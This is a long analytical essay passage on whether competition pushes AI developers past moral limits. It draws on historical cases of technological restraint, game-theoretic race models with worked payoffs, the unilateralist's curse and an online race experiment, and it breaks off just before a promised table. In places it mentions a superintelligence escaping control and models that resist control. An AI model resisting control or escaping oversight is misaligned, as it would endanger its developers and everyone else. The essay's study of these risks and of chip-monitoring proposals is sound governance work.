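Someone can accept Bostrom's conjecture and still deny that anyone has to build superintelligence this decade, with present methods, in a contest between a few companies. The claim that a technology will exist one day leaves open when it comes, who controls it and what precautions they take. Premise 4 is about AI that builders finish in a hurry while setting their moral limits aside. If patient people completed a superintelligent machine in 2080, after learning to control it, the conjecture would still hold and the machine might harm nobody.

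In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses penicillin to show how late a technology can arrive. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a determined effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. Deliberate caution can also cause long delays. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Grace also criticises the habit of treating every economic pressure as infinitely strong, which implies that if people cannot delay AI forever, they might as well not delay it at all. The strep A case supports her view that delay is possible, but it also shows that delay may hold back something people badly need.

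### Cases where limits gave way

Most of the scientists who began work on the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 the Allies had evidence that the German project had made almost no progress. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked to leave when he heard this and left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience before the bomb was ready. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

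In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat gave his colleagues' reasons for staying. The one he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. By then the project had cost close to two billion dollars and employed more than a hundred thousand people, which is what Hughes meant by momentum. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, so the case is an imperfect test. But it does show that a justification can disappear without anyone in charge asking whether the work should go on.

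*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a rare moment after the Second World War when the great powers considered giving up the atomic bomb and seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. One lesson researchers now draw for AI is that a country will not think an agreement fair if it locks in a rival's lead.

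In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and in October Oppenheimer's committee advised against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote the minority opinion, suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. President Truman did not try this. In a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could make such a bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union dropped a bomb of comparable design in November 1955.

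Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it. If he was right, the United States could not have prevented the weapon's development by abstaining alone. Nobody knows whether a joint pledge would have lasted, especially after Stalin died in March 1953.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the treaty when it opened for signature in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the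 size of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted the same ban, but only the United States kept to it. The treaty had no inspectors, so neither government could check whether the other was complying.

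### Cases where limits have held

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a method of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, or genes from viruses that cause tumours, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. The American guidelines of 1976 prohibited some experiments outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Officials relaxed the guidelines within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

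The circumstances made a pause easier. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on government grants, and the people at greatest risk from an escaped microbe were the scientists themselves. Nobody had a business to lose, since Genentech, the first large company in the field, did not start until 1976. The pause also lasted less than a year, and scientists were asked only to delay their research.

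Human reproductive cloning has met firmer resistance. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Many countries later made it a crime, although the United States has never passed a federal law against it. Almost 30 years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. Moral disgust partly explains this, but so does the difficulty of the procedure. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and trying the same with people would cause many miscarriages and perhaps deformed children. Few people want a cloned child, either. Grace finds it striking that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic alteration, even without an explicit agreement, although she thinks these technologies could make them more competitive.

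He Jiankui's experiment is a mixed case of restraint. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. That norm failed to protect the girls, who will carry the changes all their lives, but it grew stronger afterwards. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. The technique doesn't need a giant factory, so one determined person could break the norm. But he could not start an industry, because he would have to advertise for patients, which would also alert the authorities.

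Scientists warned against mirror life much earlier in the technology's development. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not harm it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Several of them had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Researchers have so far heeded the warning, but this proves little, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

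### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might decide whether a limit holds.

| Case | Military value, as people saw it | Cost | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Very high | Enormous | No, wartime secrecy | One government close to success |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Very high | Very large | Tests yes, research no | Two governments |
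| Soviet germ weapons, from the 1970s | High in Moscow, low in Washington | Large | Rarely | Many governments |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little at first | Low | Usually, through grants and publications | A limited number of laboratories |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | None | Moderate, with many failures | Probably, if a clinic sought patients | Many clinics |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | None | Low | Not until He spoke | Many laboratories |
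| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Little | Very high | Probably, at present | A few laboratories |

Cost is a poor guide to which technologies were restrained. The United States built the atomic bomb, one of the most expensive projects of its time, while scientists put off recombinant DNA experiments that they could easily afford. Having few actors did not ensure restraint either, since there were only two in 1950. Military value best distinguishes the failures of restraint from the successes. In each of the three failures, a government was at war or expected an enemy to have the same weapon, and secrecy made it harder for either side to trust the other. This supports the narrower claim in the Mechanize essay, though seven well-known cases are limited evidence.

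Although restraint did not keep nuclear weapons out of the world, it has been fairly successful in limiting which countries have them. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. Some of the states that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea, had an American promise of protection that partly took the place of a bomb. Still, these governments gave up the technology that Barnett and colleagues chose as the true test of human control.

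Some technologies have also been slowed or left unused despite their large economic value. Grace lists nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food among those that caution seems to have slowed drastically. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, yet nobody has attempted it on a large scale. But the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so a country acting alone would gain far less from geoengineering than from a new weapon.

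### The technologies nobody remembers

Any list of famous cases leans towards technologies that exist, because people remember the hydrogen bomb better than a weapon that a committee rejected. Verfassungsblog's essay describes some of the forgotten cases. Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten thousand megatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material to be scattered over an enemy. Carpenters in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. He also warns that historians tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

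A list of abandoned projects can also overstate restraint, because many of them were simply bad ideas. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early 20th century to a taste for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries may explain it just as well. By his account, projects were often abandoned because of cost, infighting or political instability, and treaties, public opinion or concern about risk were decisive in only a few cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore counts only cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm that would not directly affect them.

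Any record of restraint is also provisional, because a technology left unbuilt so far may still be built, and building it once counts as a failure. Some apparent successes may also be failures that nobody has discovered, as the ban on germ weapons was for most of the 1980s. Past cases therefore cannot disprove the claim that everything possible will be built eventually, though they do show that people sometimes leave valuable things unbuilt for decades.

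### Where AI falls

In military value, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like cloning. Verfassungsblog's essay lists other conditions that helped restraint in the past, such as long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Maas judged that AI mostly lacked these conditions. The first two have weakened since then, because several companies now earn large sums from each new model. American polls from late 2026 suggest that public aversion has grown.

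AI also differs from the bomb in a way that favours restraint. A country that builds a nuclear weapon expects it to threaten other people, while a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its makers along with everyone else. Grace compares such a system to a machine that nobody wants, and thinks people would build it only by mistake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. But a developer could still build a dangerous system because it believes the system will be safe and sees only the benefits, and no test as clear as a nuclear explosion can settle whether the developer or its critics are right.

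In practice, restraint may depend most on whether violations can be detected. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments could monitor them because so few firms can make them. This would give an AI agreement a means of verification, which the germ-weapons treaty lacked. Monitoring could fail if developers learned to train dangerous systems on a few chips, or on many small clusters in different places, so the proposed agreement would also ban research into more efficient AI chips. Its drafters expect most researchers to comply, since they want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

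*The Closing Window* (2026) asks how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, even if they do not yet want to restrain it. Under its plan, they would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make these controls useless. People could go on using existing AI systems, which the plan does not treat as catastrophically dangerous. According to *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, it is easier to stop a technology from being invented than to stop it from spreading, because a country that could never have designed it can often copy it. Once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find and watch even the small clusters that could run it.

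## How competition can push careful developers into danger

If outside limits on AI fail, developers might still limit themselves. Premise 3 of the argument is that competition and momentum override developers' moral constraints. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to study how competition could do this. In their models, developers who all understand the danger and prefer to avoid it can still make choices that increase it.

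### A game with two developers

This example is an invented game, and its numbers are not estimates. Two developers each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Each chooses either Safe, which means taking time over precautions, or Fast, which means skipping some of them. They choose at the same moment and cannot make a binding agreement. A Fast developer beats a Safe one 90 percent of the time, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner chose Safe and a 25 percent chance if the winner chose Fast.

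Each developer values winning without a catastrophe at 100, and a catastrophe at −100, whoever causes it. It values the rival winning without a catastrophe at *v*, which we first assume is 0.

Suppose one developer chooses Fast and its rival chooses Safe. The Fast developer wins 90 percent of the time, and its average payoff when it wins is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. The rival wins the other 10 percent of the time. The Fast developer then gets 0, or −100 if the rival's system causes a catastrophe, for an average of 0.05 × (−100) = −5. The overall average payoff for choosing Fast is therefore 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−5) = 44.5. The same method gives the other payoffs.

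| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses Safe | 42.5 | −13.5 |
| Developer chooses Fast | 44.5 | 12.5 |

Each developer does better by choosing Fast, whatever the rival does, so both choose it and each gets 12.5. If both had chosen Safe, each would have got 42.5, and the chance of catastrophe would have been 5 percent instead of 25. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other but, when both do so, end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

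A developer gains only 2 points by going Fast against a Safe rival, but loses 26 by staying Safe against a Fast one. Fear of being beaten is therefore a much stronger motive than the hope of taking advantage of a rival. A developer with a firm moral constraint might stay Safe anyway, but doing so alone would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 25 percent to 23, because its Fast rival would still win nine times out of ten.

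*Against racing to AGI* interprets the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes the payoffs. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

### What better character would change

The value *v* can represent how much a developer cares about a good outcome that somebody else brings about. A developer with *v* at 100 does not mind who wins. A developer with *v* at 0 has a rather extreme form of ambition, because it would be as happy with a coin toss between its own triumph and a catastrophe as with a rival's certain success.

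For any *v*, the payoffs are:

- both choose Safe: 42.5 + 0.475*v*
- Fast against a Safe rival: 44.5 + 0.095*v*
- Safe against a Fast rival: −13.5 + 0.675*v*
- both choose Fast: 12.5 + 0.375*v*

Against a Safe rival, Safe is the better choice when 0.38*v* is more than 2, which means *v* is above about 5.3. Against a Fast rival, Safe is the better choice when 0.3*v* is more than 26, which means *v* is above about 86.7. So whatever the rival does, Fast is the better choice when *v* is below about 5.3, and Safe is when *v* is above about 86.7.

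Between those values, each developer does best by doing what its rival does. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If *v* is 50, a developer should choose Safe as long as it thinks there is at least a 39 percent chance that its rival will. That threshold rises to 78 percent if *v* is 20 and falls to 7 percent if *v* is 80. Better character therefore makes cooperation easier but doesn't guarantee it. A moral constraint that others can see is also much more useful in this range. If one developer convincingly commits to Safe, the other does best by choosing Safe too, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 percent.

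Some AI executives talk as if they were in this range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Public statements like these are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either man would do. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was more pessimistic. He wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful". Someone in the middle range who believes this will choose Fast even if they would much rather have the treaty.

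Making a catastrophe only as bad as winning is good may seem strange, since a catastrophe might kill everyone. Suppose that *v* is 0 again but a catastrophe counts for more. Once it is worse than about −111, Safe is the better response to a Safe rival. But against a Fast rival, a developer would still choose Fast until a catastrophe counted for about −1,400, because staying Safe alone reduces the risk by only two percentage points. So a fairly ordinary fear of catastrophe is enough to keep two developers careful if they trust each other, but developers who distrust each other may choose Fast even when their fear is more than ten times as strong.

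### Enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams each choose a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rivals, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

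Enmity measures the same thing as *v*, but it falls as *v* rises. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The invented game's thresholds of 5.3 and 86.7 correspond to enmities of about 0.47 and 0.07.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

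Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, no team cuts its safety.

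Suppose *μ* is 2 and the enmity is 1. Two teams would both be completely safe. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. If those five teams halved their enmity, it would fall to 20 percent. The risk depends on both the enmity and the number of teams, so an increase in one can cancel the benefit of reducing the other.

However, adding teams does not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners. A weak team is less likely to win against more competitors, so an extra team can reduce the risk if *μ* is large enough.

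The most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 2, the calculated risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skipping precautions, since doing so causes harm only if it wins. When all capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

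With public information, the leading team has to lower its safety level just enough that the second team will not try to overtake it. Suppose that it leads by 0.3 and that the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would do so because it prefers even a small chance of its own success to the leader's success. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, so that the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of its lead and *e* is the enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can choose complete safety.

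An important objection to premise 3 is that developers in the lead may have time to spare. A company that is a year ahead of its rivals could spend six months on precautions and still finish first, provided it knows it is ahead and its rivals are not desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, models players who gain knowledge over time and can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. When enmity is high, a state that is slightly behind may gamble on a dangerous version of the technology because it has no other way to win, so the risk can fall if that state catches up. Raising enmity never lowers the risk in this model.

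A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level only once. In practice, a laboratory might spend much more on safety once its leaders came to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe, so learning about its own progress might make a team more careful. The objection is reasonable, because a developer that learns how powerful its system is will often learn something about its dangers too.

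### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Armstrong's teams can always improve their chance of winning by reducing safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

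They also find a critical market size above which firms race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving it. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it is in the race, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

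Suppose that in the invented game *v* stays at 0, but a Fast winner causes a catastrophe 60 percent of the time. Winning by going Fast is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, which is worse than if neither developer had built anything. But a developer that drops out while its rival continues Fast can expect −60. Choosing Safe against a Fast rival gives it −45, compared with −40 if both choose Fast. Each developer would be much better off if both chose Safe, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone while the other is committed to Fast.

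Competitive pressure might explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and ask governments to regulate their companies. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure on it to sacrifice safety, and not only out of public spirit. This explanation fits what executives say, but sincere concern would fit equally well.

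Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the market. In some markets, especially those with few competitors, extra resources may make it safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety. A government that limited every company's computing power could therefore increase the danger in such a market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see a case for a public project that puts safety first, because private firms might respond by becoming more cautious.

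### When rivals can watch each other

AI developers release new models every few months, watch what their competitors release and change their plans in response. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance carries some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops no longer adds to that risk and can keep selling what it has already built.

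If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a certain point. Past that point, the danger would outweigh the extra profit even for a firm whose rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there can therefore expect its rival to notice and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, this reasoning fails, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

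Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If the firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, as in the middle range of the invented game. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait and stop second. This can destroy an agreement that depended on both stopping immediately. Once detection becomes fast enough, stopping first is safe again.

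Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", where the leader slows to the speed of safety research. They find three ranges, as in the invented game, but here the ranges depend on the size of the danger, not the developers' character. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable. When it is high, pacing is stable but constant racing is not.

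The boundaries depend on how much a firm's profits grow as its own technology improves (*α*), how much they shrink as its rival's improves (*β*), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development (*g*). Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and constant racing cannot last when the danger is above (1 − *g*)*α*. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The width of this range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows as each firm loses more from its rival's progress. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier.

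The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Pacing would be even easier if they also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else. So competition does not always override restraint, even among selfish firms, which is a problem for any version of premise 3 in which competition must override restraint. But these firms agree on how dangerous their technology is. A real developer that believed the danger was low would see a reason to race even if its rival was worried enough to pace.

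Secrecy also makes pacing harder. A developer may have a much better model internally than the one it sells, and could race for months before anyone noticed. By the time its rival responded, the developer would have a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could reduce this problem, since each firm would know sooner if the other started racing.

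This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases risk, but the two models make different assumptions about how players can respond. Armstrong's teams cannot react after seeing a rival cut safety, so information only helps them judge how far to cut their own. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's racing by racing too, and knowing this may stop them from starting. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is probably closer to today's AI industry, where development is gradual and companies compete again with every new model.

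### Changing the payoffs

Societies can change what competitors gain and lose, which counts against the view that competition makes catastrophe inevitable. The table shows three such changes that don't require the developers to become better people, and how each would affect the invented game when *v* starts at 0.

| Change | Safe is best against a Safe rival if | Safe is best whatever the rival does if |
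|---|---|---|
| The winner gives the loser part of its 100 | the share is above 3.4 | the share is above 45 |
| A developer that causes a catastrophe pays damages | the damages are above 10 | the damages are above 217 |
| Customers prefer careful developers, so Fast wins less often | Fast beats Safe less than 86% of the time | Fast beats Safe less than 67% of the time |

Small changes are enough to make careful behaviour stable between developers who trust each other, but protecting a developer that expects its rival to cheat takes much larger ones.

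*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model to cover an agreement to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, firms promise, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The paper also points out that firms may already prefer a rival's success to a disaster, for example if coming first matters less than people think or if a disaster would damage an economy they depend on.

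*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when competition is strong enough and nothing changes the payoffs, firms enter a "suicide region" in which they invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. In its account, liability can discourage carelessness even though nobody would be left to sue after the worst catastrophes. A developer about to release a badly aligned system cannot know whether people would survive the resulting disaster. The same failure could cause a survivable disaster or an unsurvivable one, so the fear of paying for the former also discourages the carelessness that could lead to the latter.

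The argument for liability is good, but the size of the damages is a problem. In the invented game, damages would have to be more than twice the value of winning before Safe was always the best choice. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a court couldn't collect 217 from a company that has 100. Compulsory insurance might help with smaller disasters, though there is also a limit to what insurers can pay.

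### Whether safety and speed conflict

The third change in the table comes from an objection to the whole idea of a race between safety and speed, which is that safety can help sell a product. Few businesses want an AI agent that deletes their files or gives customers' data to strangers, so a company whose models behave well may win customers from one whose models do not. One participant in the discussion *AI arms race* similarly argued that developers need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all, because if a system can add new programs to itself and its builders have not solved the problem of controlling it, harmful programs will thrive inside it.

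Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example of safety research helping a product. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers who worried about controlling advanced AI did much of the early work on this method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

How far competition pushes developers into danger depends on which dangers customers can see. Airlines compete hard and still fly safely, partly because passengers notice crashes and avoid the airlines that have them. Users can tell within a week whether an AI agent is reliable at ordinary tasks, but they can't tell whether a future model will resist control, and each would bear only a tiny share of the harm if it did. So the market probably rewards safety that makes products pleasant to use more than safety that prevents catastrophe.

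Developers can also take more risks as safety improves. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer sometimes increases the total danger, because players then choose a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided, much as some drivers go faster when their car has better brakes. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the danger.

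The race models assume that safety and speed conflict, so they cannot establish the size of that conflict. In Armstrong's model, teams lose a point of their score for every point of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms have to take resources from safety to increase speed. The models show what follows if there is a conflict, so someone can accept all of their mathematics and still doubt that there is one.

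Even models with more realistic numbers should be read with caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the companies race. If they all followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, it would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

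Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research and then calculated how strongly they would have to compete for that to be their best choice. His results therefore cannot show how hard companies really race.

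Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful, although they depend on the same assumptions. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could otherwise race freely, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down by less, and risk would fall much less than under a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord could make development safer but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

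### Mistakes by well-meaning developers

More developers could mean more danger even if there were no rivalry and every developer cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether doing it would be for the best.

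Suppose ten well-meaning developers are considering the same dangerous project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. With two developers it would be 19 percent, and with twenty it would be 88 percent. In general, if *N* developers each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

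None of these developers is selfish, and as a group they are no more likely to overestimate a project than to underestimate it. But the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few of them could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

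A mistake of this kind can have the same effect as bad character. In the invented game, a developer with *v* at 50 that trusts its rival will choose Safe, which is worth about 66, over Fast, which is worth only 49. If the same developer, with its values unchanged, wrongly believes that a Fast winner causes a catastrophe 10 percent of the time instead of 25, it will think Fast is worth 76 and choose that.

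The 65 percent figure depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance that anyone went ahead would be only 10 percent, but none of them would object when they were wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand stronger reasons before acting alone. In one of their examples, if only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the project seems to have positive value. If four people are able to act, each should wait until its apparent value is one standard deviation above zero. Critics can reply that such caution would have prevented many good things that began with someone ignoring everyone else. Daniel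 Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them would probably have disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history contains many useful mavericks, but suspect that people remember the successful ones better. This defence is also weaker for AI than for Ellsberg's leak if a mistake with AI could be irreversible.

The problem also works in reverse, when one person can block something that needs everyone's consent. Suppose a pause in AI development would be wise but requires all ten developers to join. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause will fail 65 percent of the time.

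## Experiments on competition and moral conduct

In the race models, developers always choose whatever best serves their aims. Real people may stick to their principles even when this puts them at a disadvantage, or they may misjudge the situation. Economists study this by paying volunteers to play simplified games in which the choice that earns more money also carries a risk or harms somebody else. If competition overrides moral constraints (premise 3), people who compete should behave worse than people who do not.

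### A technological race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online ran imaginary companies in a race for "technological supremacy". Each person played against one randomly chosen competitor. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

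Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in the short run. A player who chose it against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points for the round, while the rival earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

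Playing Unsafe risked a "setback" at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

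The table shows how many points a player could expect on average if neither player ever changed course.

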